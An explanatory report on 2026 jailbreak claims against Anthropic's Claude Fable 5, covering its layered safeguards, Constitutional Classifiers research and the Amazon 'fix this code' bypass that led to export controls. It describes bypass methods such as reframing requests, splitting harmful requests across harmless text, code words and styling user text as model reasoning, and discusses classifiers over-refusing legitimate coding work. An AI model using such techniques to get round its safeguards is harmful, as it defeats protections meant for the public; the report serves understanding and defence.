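# Jailbreak claims against frontier AI models: multi-agent prompting, character substitution and narrative framing

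## What a jailbreak has to get past

The AI company Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. That month, an independent researcher who uses the name Pliny the Liberator said that a mix of multi-agent prompting, character substitution and narrative framing had bypassed the model's safeguards. Anthropic disputed this, telling the trade publication SecurityWeek that the researcher's post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems.

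A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get help that its safeguards are meant to prevent. The models here are large language models, which developers train first to continue text, using very large collections of it, and then to work as assistants. Each of the three techniques changes the form of the request that reaches the model. Multi-agent prompting uses several model instances to write, split up or refine requests. Character substitution replaces letters with look-alikes or encodings, so that the text reads the same but a computer stores it differently. Narrative framing places the request inside a story, a role, a lesson or a professional purpose.

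At the start of 2025, most deployed models relied mainly on refusal training to stop jailbreaks. Fable 5 was released with layers of refusal training, classifiers, access controls and monitoring, so that the failure of one layer would not necessarily let a jailbreak succeed. How much a claimed jailbreak matters depends largely on which of these layers it got past.

### Refusal as a learned tendency

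A model trained only to continue text has no consistent tendency to refuse requests. Developers add this tendency in a later phase called post-training. People and other models supply or rate answers to a great many requests, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the model is likely to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. This training changes probabilities and doesn't add code that stops the model when a certain subject comes up. The chance of a refusal depends on all the text the model is given, including the operator's standing instructions, the earlier turns, the stated purpose and even the style of the prose.

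The habit of refusing is strong when a harmful request is made plainly. For its *System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied Fable 5, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the extra safeguards, on harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages. Mythos 5 responded harmlessly 97.09% of the time, and it refused only 0.03% of a second set of sensitive but legitimate requests. Fable 5, with its classifiers running, scored 96.94% on the harmful set, a difference within the margin of error. The new classifiers cover a handful of subjects, so across most of the usage policy the model's own refusals block harmful requests.

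Deliberate jailbreak attempts succeed far more often than plain requests. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), a 2024 model whose only safeguard was refusal training, on jailbreak attempts aimed at chemical-weapons questions. It blocked 14% of them. The set was hard because the researchers had removed prompts that failed to draw a harmful answer even from a model without refusal training, and the model tested is now old. Still, the gap between 97% on plain requests and 14% on disguised ones is far too large to attribute to the choice of model.

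A study by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, which the software developer Simon Willison summarised in June 2026, describes one way context does this. A chat model receives the operator's instructions, its own earlier reasoning and the user's words as a single stream of text, with markers identifying each part. The researchers found that models relied more on the style of a passage than on the markers, so user text written like a model's private reasoning could override the training. When they reworded the attacks to remove that resemblance but keep the same meaning for a human reader, average success fell from 61% to 10%. The drop shows that a refusal can depend heavily on features a person would barely notice. One of the susceptible models was gpt-oss-20b, a small model with public weights, and the percentages don't directly measure Fable 5's susceptibility.

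Context can also make a model more likely to refuse. Anthropic's reviewers described a test in which a simulated user asked for the parts of a covert influence campaign one at a time, presenting each as a separate technical question. Mythos 5 declined the later requests because of what the user had already assembled through the earlier ones.

### The path of a request

When Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026, the first barrier was access to the models. Anthropic released the same weights under two names. Only vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend critical software, got Mythos 5, which had the safeguards in high-risk fields lifted. Everyone else got Fable 5. Security professionals whose work the new safeguards would block could apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which allows that work on an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

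The next layer is the safety classifier, a separate AI system that reads requests or outputs and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Traditionally, an input classifier checks the request before the model begins, and an output classifier checks the answer as the model generates it. Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards combine these checks in one system with two stages. First, a probe screens all traffic. The probe is a small mathematical function that computes a harm score from the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the network produces while processing text. Anything the probe flags goes to a language model trained as a classifier, and the two scores together determine whether to block. Other classifiers at launch covered biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training on its outputs, and work on building rival frontier models. According to Anthropic's help page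 *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which now also covers Fable 5.2, the checks apply to everything the model reads, including files, web results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

If nothing stops the request, the model answers or refuses, and its output is checked as it writes. Chat products show words as the model produces them, so an output check has to be able to cut off an answer partway through. In the 2025 tests by Sharma and colleagues, one report at first looked like a complete break of the system, but the researchers found that a deployment fault had let participants receive up to 128 tokens (word fragments) after the classifier had already flagged the answer.

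The block may also come late on long tasks. Anthropic ran Fable 5 on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after 27 turns on average, so a flagged session can contain a good deal of unblocked work.

A blocked request usually still got an answer, because most interfaces passed it to Opus 4.8 and told the user so. This is known as fallback. It denies an attacker the stronger model's extra capability, which is large on some tasks. When given crashes in the Firefox browser and asked to build an exploit, Mythos 5 without safeguards produced a full working one in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. Fallback also makes screenshots harder to use as proof of a jailbreak, because an alarming answer in a Fable 5 conversation may have come from the weaker model.

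The one exception to the notice was for requests about building frontier language models, where Anthropic at first limited the model's effectiveness without telling the user. Willison, citing Wired, recorded that Anthropic apologised after protests and moved to a visible fallback. Biology requests blocked on the Fable models now go to Claude Opus 5, while blocked cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8. Attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning get no substitute answer.

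Monitoring comes last, after the answer has gone out and can't be recalled. With the launch, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic on models of this class, the trade site VKTR reported. The company analyses stored traffic for patterns of misuse, which can reveal that a series of innocent-looking requests belonged to one project. A check on a single exchange may miss that connection.

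### Thresholds and the safety margin

A classifier of this kind returns a score, and the system blocks anything that scores above a threshold the operator chooses. A high threshold blocks only blatant requests and can let disguised ones through. Lowering it blocks disguised requests too, along with legitimate ones from people such as chemistry teachers and network administrators. Changing the threshold can't reduce both kinds of error at once, so reducing both requires a better classifier.

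Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post from the end of June, describes a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the classifier is deliberately set to block so that only requests that look clearly safe can pass. Anthropic made this band much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The margin helps against jailbreaks because a disguise works by making a harmful request score lower than it should. With a wide margin, the score has to fall further before the request gets through, so a disguise that lowers it only slightly still leaves the request blocked.

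In a later post, Anthropic explained where the band lies for cybersecurity. The classifiers are meant to block prohibited uses, such as ransomware and other malware, and high-risk dual uses, such as writing exploits. Security professionals write exploits every day, but the system cannot distinguish their work from crime without information about the user. Low-risk dual use includes finding flaws that other widely available models can already find. Much of that category gets through, and a large fraction falls inside the margin. Benign work such as debugging should pass, and the company counts any block as a false positive.

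The safeguards burden ordinary users. Anthropic said at launch that they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. The rate depends on the work, since someone who writes poetry will never trigger the classifiers and someone who maintains servers may do so daily. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent evaluators could not fully test the model because it refused some of their prompts or rerouted them to Opus 4.8, and that the fallback rate on one programming benchmark was 100%.

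The boundary between blocked and allowed requests also changes over time, so a jailbreak result or false-refusal rate applies only to the classifier running when it was measured. In late June, Anthropic added a cybersecurity classifier aimed at one reported bypass and accepted that it would flag more harmless coding requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes an August update after which the biology classifier flags far fewer benign requests.

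### Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 and 2026

Fable 5's cyber safeguards descend from Anthropic's work on Constitutional Classifiers, first published in January 2025. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about permitted and restricted content. For example, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, while explaining how to purify restricted chemicals is not. Sharma and colleagues had a helpful-only model, which is trained to assist but never to refuse, write requests and answers of both kinds. They produced more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in known jailbreak styles, then trained an input classifier and an output classifier on the result.

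The researchers tested two systems, which later accounts often confuse. The first was a prototype, which they recruited people to attack. Through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for security flaws, they invited 405 participants, of whom an estimated 183 took an active part. They offered up to $15,000 for a single technique that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an answer as a success if it earned at least half as many points as an unguarded model's answer. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) and filed 113 reports. No report contained successful answers to all ten questions, and none had more than five when the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave.

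The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which is too much for a commercial product. The thousands of hours are therefore evidence of the strength of a system that nobody would deploy.

A second version, which covered only chemical weapons, used smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted content and recalibrated thresholds. It cut the success rate of automated jailbreak attempts not used in training from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations, and required 23.7% more computation. The published paper tested this version only with automated attacks. Human attackers tried to break it in a public demonstration in February 2025. The Decoder (2025), citing a post by Anthropic's Jan Leike, reported that someone got through all eight levels after some 300,000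 messages and 3,700 collective hours. No one had by then found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful requests. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* later acknowledged that a bounty programme had found one against the first generation.

The successor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), came out in January 2026. The researchers first attacked the old design and found that it was weak because it judged requests and answers separately. An attacker could scatter a harmful request through harmless material and have the model reassemble it, or tell the model to use code words so that its answer looked harmless without the request. They therefore built an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the request that led to it. This used 50% more computation than the old pair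 of classifiers, so they added a first-stage classifier that uses less computation and passes on only suspicious exchanges. Finally, they replaced that first stage with a probe, which needs far less computation because it uses activations the guarded model has already computed. For one openly available model, they estimated that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small external classifier.

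They tested each design with paid red teaming, authorised attempts to break a system to find its weaknesses. They counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | Production traffic refused | Compute overhead (old design = 100) |
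|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe plus classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final design. Its one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and no attack got the model to answer all eight questions. Anthropic estimates that the design adds about 1% to computation.

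The reduction in compute is clear, but the evidence for greater robustness rests on small counts. At the old rate of 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries, 198,000 queries would have produced between three and four on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. That calculation treats the queries as independent, which they are not, since one person may try hundreds of variants of the same idea. Pooling the three newer designs gives stronger evidence, since eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries is less than half the old rate, but the questions, the payments and the guarded models also changed between tests.

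Anthropic's claim of an 87% drop in false refusals compares a rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% published in 2025. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design with their own calibration, its rate was 0.073%, so the like-for-like drop is about a third. Per million requests, 0.05% means 500 refusals and 0.38% means 3,800, while the 2025 prototype would have refused 440,000.

According to a footnote in the paper, expert red-teamers working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks against the two-stage cascade, using substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty programme had found none. The number of hours in a red-teaming result therefore means little unless the reader also knows who spent them and what tools they had.

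### The arithmetic of layers

Invented rates show what layering can and cannot do. Suppose that a certain kind of disguised request gets the model to comply 10% of the time, and that two classifiers each miss 5% of such requests. If the three failures are independent, the share that gets through is

0.10 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00025,

or 0.025%, one attempt in 4,000. Now suppose that the failures coincide: both classifiers miss the same requests, and the model complies with every one of those. Then 5% get through, which is 200 times as many, and the second classifier has contributed nothing. An attacker who can keep trying will feel the difference. At one success in 4,000, it takes about 4,000 fresh attempts to reach a 63% chance of getting through at least once. At 5%, it takes about 20.

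Real systems lie somewhere between. Sharma and colleagues measured the layers on a sample of prompts from their red-teaming exercise. A model with no refusal training gave a successful answer to only about 16% of the prompts, because many attackers had softened their questions until little harm was left in them. Refusal training brought the figure down to 14%, an input classifier to 2%, and an output classifier to 0.5%. The classifiers accounted for almost all of the reduction on this sample, as one would expect when attackers write prompts to defeat refusals.

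Two classifiers built from similar models and trained on the same examples will tend to miss the same unfamiliar disguises, so an attack that gets past one is more likely to get past the other. Cunningham and colleagues checked for this by comparing how different detectors ranked the same set of jailbreak attempts. The probe's rankings agreed less with an external classifier's than two external classifiers' rankings did with each other, although all the detectors had learned from the same kind of data. Averaging the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than averaging two classifiers. Adding a different kind of detector can therefore help more than adding another of the same kind, even when the different one uses less compute.

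Even so, low correlation between the layers' failures on a fixed set of past attacks offers limited reassurance, because an attacker can search for requests on which every layer fails. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) found that an open-source test pipeline stopped ordinary attacks on the most dangerous requests but failed on most of those requests when the attack targeted its layers one after another.

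### Past the refusal, or past the system

In reply to the June claim, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that its strongest protections are classifiers that operate separately from the model, so they stay in force even if someone talks the model out of its refusals. That description is mostly accurate. Fable 5's second-stage classifier is a different model with its own weights, so getting Fable 5 to go along with a story does not get the story past the classifier. The first stage is less separate than the statement suggests, because its probe takes its input from Fable 5's own activations. Anthropic argues, plausibly, that attackers can steer what a model writes much more easily than they can steer its internal representations, but this makes the separation a matter of degree.

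For subjects that no classifier covers, the model's refusal is the only thing that blocks an answer on the spot, so a user who gets past it faces only later monitoring. Whether that counts as a jailbreak depends partly on the definition. Anthropic's spokesperson reserved the term for techniques that defeat the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. In a post about two weeks later, Anthropic used the word more broadly and sorted jailbreaks by what they unlock.

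In that scheme, a minor jailbreak gets a request past the classifiers but only into the safety margin, or at most into ambiguous territory. The model does something the system would normally block but that was unlikely to do harm. The company classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June as minor. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific harmful behaviour, so an attacker who needs the next step must start again. A universal jailbreak unlocks the whole class of harmful behaviours.

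Universal jailbreaks worry developers most because serious harm usually takes many steps. Sharma and colleagues present a simple model, which they call illustrative, in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, a figure taken from their most successful participant. The chance of getting detailed answers at all ten of ten steps is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. With a universal jailbreak, getting all ten is close to certain. Like the arithmetic of layers, the model treats the steps as independent, although a real attacker can retry a failed step or switch to another technique.

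The term "universal jailbreak" has no fixed threshold. The 2025 paper defines it as a jailbreak that works on the vast majority of queries in a domain and draws out highly detailed answers. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 sets the threshold at most or all cyber tasks. Cunningham and colleagues set it at a majority of target queries, but report that no attack answered all eight of their questions. The single high-risk vulnerability in their final system drew answers to at least six of the eight at half detail or better, which is a majority.

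## The claims made against Claude Fable 5

Less than a week after Claude Fable 5's public release, Pliny the Liberator and researchers at Amazon separately claimed that its safeguards had failed. Pliny posted screenshots on the social network X. The Amazon researchers wrote a report, which came to the attention of the White House and led to export controls that took the model offline until 1 July. Many accounts merge these two claims, although they involved different people, methods and evidence. Pliny made a third, much broader claim on 24 July.

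### Pliny's screenshots

Fable 5 opened to the public on Tuesday 9 June. Soon afterwards Pliny, who is known for jailbreaking AI models, announced on X that they had "liberated" it. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny said multi-agent prompting had extracted useful information from the model on cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. Several screenshots accompanied the claim. Botcrawl, a small news site, lists more techniques, including character substitution.

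Because Pliny used the techniques together, the screenshots don't show which of them mattered. One technique may have been enough, or the model might have answered the plain question without any of them. Each screenshot records only one success, so a tester would have to send the same requests many times, with and without each technique, and count the failures as well as the successes.

Pliny also released what they presented as Fable 5's system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places ahead of every conversation. The text covered the model's personality and tone, its safety classifiers, its fallback behaviour and the logic of its refusals. Language models can write a convincing prompt that is partly invented, so only Anthropic could check the text against the original. Even a genuine copy would be weak evidence of a jailbreak in the sense that matters here, because the instructions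 are already in the model's context and it can repeat them without any dangerous knowledge. The classifiers also keep running even if people have read a description of them. System prompts had leaked before, and in 2025 Willison analysed both the published and the leaked system prompts of Claude 4.

Anthropic examined Pliny's examples and told SecurityWeek that some of the outputs did not come from Fable 5. This is plausible, because the system can fall back to Opus 4.8 and other models also write text in a multi-agent set-up. Anthropic could look up the conversations in its stored traffic, but outsiders had only the images, and a cropped screenshot might not show the notice that the system had switched models.

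The company said the outputs that did come from Fable 5 contained only general information from public sources and gave no meaningful help towards real-world harm. A chemist or a security engineer could check whether the information was public by comparing the visible text with textbooks and websites, at least where a screenshot showed the whole answer. But even when every fact is public, a model can help by collecting scattered facts, correcting errors in them and fitting them to one person's situation. The Constitutional Classifiers tests used a stricter measure, comparing answers with those of an unguarded model. For Fable 5 that model would be Mythos 5, which only Anthropic and its vetted partners could run. The company's reply, as SecurityWeek reported it, mentions no such comparison.

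Anthropic described the technique as coaxing the model to continue after it had refused in conversation, a long-standing weakness of nearly all large language models. The classifiers are designed to stay active after the model stops refusing, as Anthropic pointed out, but that doesn't tell us how they handled these answers. If Fable 5 wrote an answer on a subject they cover, such as chemistry, the classifiers didn't block it, either because it was harmless or because the disguise worked. None of the classifiers Anthropic described at launch covers psychological manipulation, so the answers in the screenshots on that subject only had to get past the model's own refusal.

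Anthropic also reviewed recent usage more widely and found no evidence that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content. A disguised request that gets past a classifier during the conversation might also get past a later review, though reviewers have more time and can look at whole sessions. Because the finding covers only "genuinely dangerous" content, it doesn't rule out bypasses that produced something harmless. Amazon's researchers found what Anthropic considers a bypass of this kind in the same week.

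Both sides had a stake in the answer. Pliny's reputation rests on breaking new models quickly. Anthropic had just launched its most capable public model and was preparing an initial public offering after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion, as Herrera and Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune's *The week that changed AI*. Anthropic's interest doesn't make its account false, and several of its points fit what is known about the system. But without Pliny's full transcripts or Anthropic's logs, outsiders could not confirm either version.

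Some commentators accepted the claim anyway. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote that the model's restriction on creating cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". Independent testing supports a more limited conclusion. For the *CTI Report*, a threat-intelligence publication from the security company Intrinsec, testers tried to get malware and exploits from Fable 5 and failed every time, even when they persisted, but they did get convincing phishing messages and ransom notes. This pattern fits a system whose classifiers concentrate on technical attacks and leave much of the rest to the model's judgement.

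Pliny probably did get Fable 5 to answer some requests it had first declined. Anthropic came close to conceding this in its reply. The public evidence does not show that the technique defeated the classifiers or produced help that an attacker couldn't easily have found elsewhere.

### Two claims merged into one

0DIN, a company that tests AI models for jailbreaks, wrote that Pliny's viral post was the "proximate cause" of the export controls. In the same article, 0DIN advertised its own count of 11 working jailbreaks of Fable 5 before access ended, compared with 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. The drop suggests that the newer safeguards stopped many familiar attacks, although the testing of Fable 5 was incomplete. 0DIN's claim about what caused the controls is much harder to support.

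David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, said the jailbreak came from a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government. That description fits Amazon, not a pseudonymous researcher on X. Amazon invests in Anthropic, sells its models through a cloud service and was among the first companies to receive Mythos. Anthropic also identified a report by Amazon's researchers as the trigger.

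Pliny's posts may still have had some influence. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* says officials were reportedly alarmed by Amazon's report and by another, unnamed researcher who said they had jailbroken the model. At least five other companies called senior officials on the evening of 11 June and the following morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Even if one of those calls concerned the screenshots, the technical dispute that followed was about Amazon's test.

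### What Amazon's researchers did

Amazon has not published the report. The most detailed public description is in Katie Moussouris's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Anthropic had given her a copy of the report to get her opinion. Moussouris founded Luta Security, co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software flaws and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the controls. She told The Atlantic, as quoted by Willison, that Anthropic was not paying her.

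By her account, the researchers asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review code for security problems. Some of it was open-source software with flaws already listed in public catalogues, and some was new code in which the researchers had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused. When they asked it to repair the code instead, it complied, and they turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs, using a series of manual steps.

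The researchers changed the stated task from finding flaws to fixing them. This loosely resembles narrative framing because it changes the purpose of the request, but they didn't need to invent a purpose, since people ordinarily ask programming assistants to repair code. The method used no look-alike letters, story or team of helper models.

The change could still matter to an attacker. Kahn (2026) explains in *'Fix this code'* that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so a repair also reveals where the flaw was. Someone who submitted another organisation's code could in principle learn where to attack it. They would still have to work out how to exploit the flaw, unless the model did that too.

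Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its first public account, described a demonstration that identified a small number of known, minor flaws. On 30 June Anthropic added that the model had, in one case, produced code showing how a flaw could be exploited. Moussouris had described the researchers' final product as scripts for testing patches. These descriptions can refer to the same thing, because a script that triggers a flaw can also check whether a repair has worked. Security professionals call such a script a proof of concept. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, told Axios (*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026) that this was the capability that seemed to have alarmed the White House.

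### From a test to an export control

Amazon told Anthropic about the finding promptly, according to Herrera and Nolan. Reports disagree about how it then reached the government. Herrera and Nolan, citing two people familiar with Amazon, write that chief executive Andy Jassy mentioned it on Thursday 11 June during a scheduled call with White House officials about something else. The officials suggested raising it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day and added that the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, including those of other companies, were a concern.

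The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected other accounts a few days later in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, and these put the conversation on Friday. The Financial Times reported that Jassy had raised general concerns about frontier models rather than a problem specific to Anthropic. A White House official told WIRED that Jassy called Bessent directly about Fable 5's vulnerabilities. The reason for the test is also in dispute. One explanation is that Amazon routinely tests software that runs on its systems, as Fable 5 does, while an anonymous source told Mowshowitz that the White House had asked for the test.

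Amazon's statements don't settle these questions. A spokesperson said that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. When Fable 5 came back, Amy Herzog, the cloud division's chief information security officer, wrote in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that Amazon was excited to offer the model again. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and had a good deal to lose from the shutdown, so it is hard to see a purely commercial motive for exaggerating the finding.

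Accounts differ on what happened between the government and Anthropic on Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call that it had 90 minutes to take down both models because of an unspecified national security threat. Anthropic's representatives answered that the bypass was simple and that other models could produce the same results.

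Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) classes it as an "is-informed letter", which the department uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to Fable or Mythos, inside or outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. A script that Willison had left running got its last reply from Fable 5 just before 10 p.m. Eastern time.

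That outcome seems to have been intended. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick that the order meant the model could not remain available, and Lutnick replied, "That's the point," according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Mowshowitz.

### The government's reasons

Sacks gave the fullest public defence in a post the next day. In the post, which Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises, Sacks said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model and had acted "reluctantly" when Amodei refused. Sacks also rejected Anthropic's view that the bypass was minor. On this view, a bypass is serious regardless of what its first user obtained, because only the safeguards keep the public from Mythos's full abilities.

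Anthropic's Firefox tests partly support this argument. Mythos 5 without safeguards did much better in them than Opus 4.8, so a complete bypass would give an attacker far more capability than the weaker model could. An official told Axios that the administration did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because none had reached Mythos's level. This would explain why the order did not cover models that could reproduce Amazon's results. But the argument assumes that the same method would also unlock the stronger abilities, and the published descriptions of Amazon's test don't show that.

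The government put little evidence of its own on record. Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Just Security, a law and policy site, noted that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons. The members of Congress who wrote to the Commerce Department on 18 June had to piece together the order's contents from public accounts and conversations with experts (letter posted by Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026).

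At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, would not confirm or deny Jassy's role. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler said, according to S&P Global (2026), and attributed the decision to the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models. Kessler said the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one.

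Officials may have had other motives. In *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this during the talks about the jailbreak. According to the White House's account in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), however, the administration had first threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, over access to Mythos by a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

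The government had considered controls before anyone at Amazon tested Fable 5, and its relations with Anthropic were already poor because of a dispute over military use of the company's models. The severity of its response is therefore not a reliable guide to how serious the jailbreak was.

### How serious was the bypass?

Moussouris denied that Amazon had found a guardrail bypass. She argued that defenders need a model to find bugs, fix them and write tests that confirm the fixes, and that the prompts worked because they were defensive requests. Mowshowitz wrote more bluntly that there had been no jailbreak. Yet Fable 5 had refused to review the code and then, after a change of wording, did work that depended on finding the same flaws. If the safeguards were meant to stop the first request, the second got around them. Anthropic accepted this in a later post and called the technique a bypass,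 but placed what it unlocked in the safety margin.

Moussouris makes a stronger point about harm. Nothing she describes suggests that Fable 5 found an unknown flaw in software people use or carried out an attack from start to finish. Stamos made a similar distinction, telling Axios that only the Mythos models could turn a proof of concept into a fully autonomous chain of attacks, and that nobody could give Fable 5 the entire Linux kernel and have it find every security bug. Stamos said Amazon wasn't claiming otherwise.

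Stamos organised an open letter against the controls, which about 100 security professionals had signed by 15 June, according to Kahn. The signatories included people from Nvidia, Google, Adobe and Zoom. They wrote that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models and the Chinese model Kimi could do the same kind of review. The letter is good evidence of what practitioners already did with other models. It is weaker evidence about Amazon's test, because Moussouris appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report, and she acknowledged that her fellow signatories had not.

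Anthropic reported on 30 June that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had identified in Amazon's report. It also tried at least eight other models on the single exploit demonstration, including the small and inexpensive Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce it. So on these tasks the jailbreak gave an attacker almost no help beyond what existing tools already provide.

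This is the best evidence that Amazon's demonstration was harmless. It comes from Anthropic, which has a stake in the result, but two of the comparison models are from other developers, and anyone with access to the models and the code could repeat the test. By contrast, Simula, a Norwegian research institute, found in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in Anthropic's technical report, partly because they depend on internal test systems and very large computing budgets. Simula adds that other AI companies have similar practices.

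The comparison doesn't settle Sacks's concern, though. Every model tested could do the task, so it was too easy to distinguish a strong model from a weak one. The researchers would have got the same answers on this code even if the bypass had given them Mythos's full abilities. The flaws in the open-source portion were also already public, and descriptions of them may have been in a model's training data.

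Mowshowitz compared the objection to pointing out that an escaped bear ate only two flowers, when the escape itself should worry people. To test whether the bypass reached abilities the safeguards exist to contain, Mowshowitz proposed an experiment on real, unpatched software with a flaw that Mythos has found and exploited but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Someone who doesn't know where the flaw is would try to exploit it through Fable 5 with Amazon's technique, while others tried with the two weaker models. If the Fable 5 user did better, that would show that the bypass reached those abilities.

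Anthropic stated that the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but its post describes only the reproduction on weaker models and no experiment on difficult targets. Some indirect evidence supports its view. The safeguards had flagged nearly every run of ExploitBench, which suggests that a user who got past the first block would have met others during sustained exploit work. Amazon's method also required people to do part of the work by hand. On the available evidence, the bypass was real but narrow and had almost no demonstrated harm. How far it could have gone on difficult targets is unknown.

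A narrow jailbreak of Fable 5 was unsurprising. SC Media reported, citing Anthropic's own material, that participants in a public bounty programme before launch made about 100,000 attempts on the model's cyber safeguards and found two jailbreaks, each of which worked on a specific, fairly simple task. Anthropic argued on 12 June that no developer could release a new model if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall it. It said every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to some jailbreak of this type.

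### The repair and its price

The administration wanted a fix, but Moussouris had warned that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would make the model worse for defence. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new safety classifier, working with the government, to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which can find the same flaws. In a very small fraction of cases Fable 5 may still reply, though the company says the reply won't contain enough detail to help an attacker.

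The 99% figure measures the classifier only against the technique it was trained to stop. That technique is close to what researchers call a static attack, which applies a fixed change to every request. An adaptive attacker would see the block and try a different wording or purpose, and Anthropic's post doesn't give a rate for such attempts. It also leaves out the number of trials, so readers cannot tell how precise "over 99%" is.

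Part of Moussouris's prediction came true. The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. These blocks are errors by the company's own standard, but it gave no figure for the increase and said it would keep refining the classifier. After the model's return, Moussouris still complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders and waste computing power while the bugs remain in the software.

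The repair thus protected against one request that had not been shown to be very dangerous, and it inconvenienced programmers doing harmless work. It may still have been sensible. The fix helped to bring the model back, and if the bypass could have led to something worse on harder targets, closing it had value that Amazon's test would not reveal.

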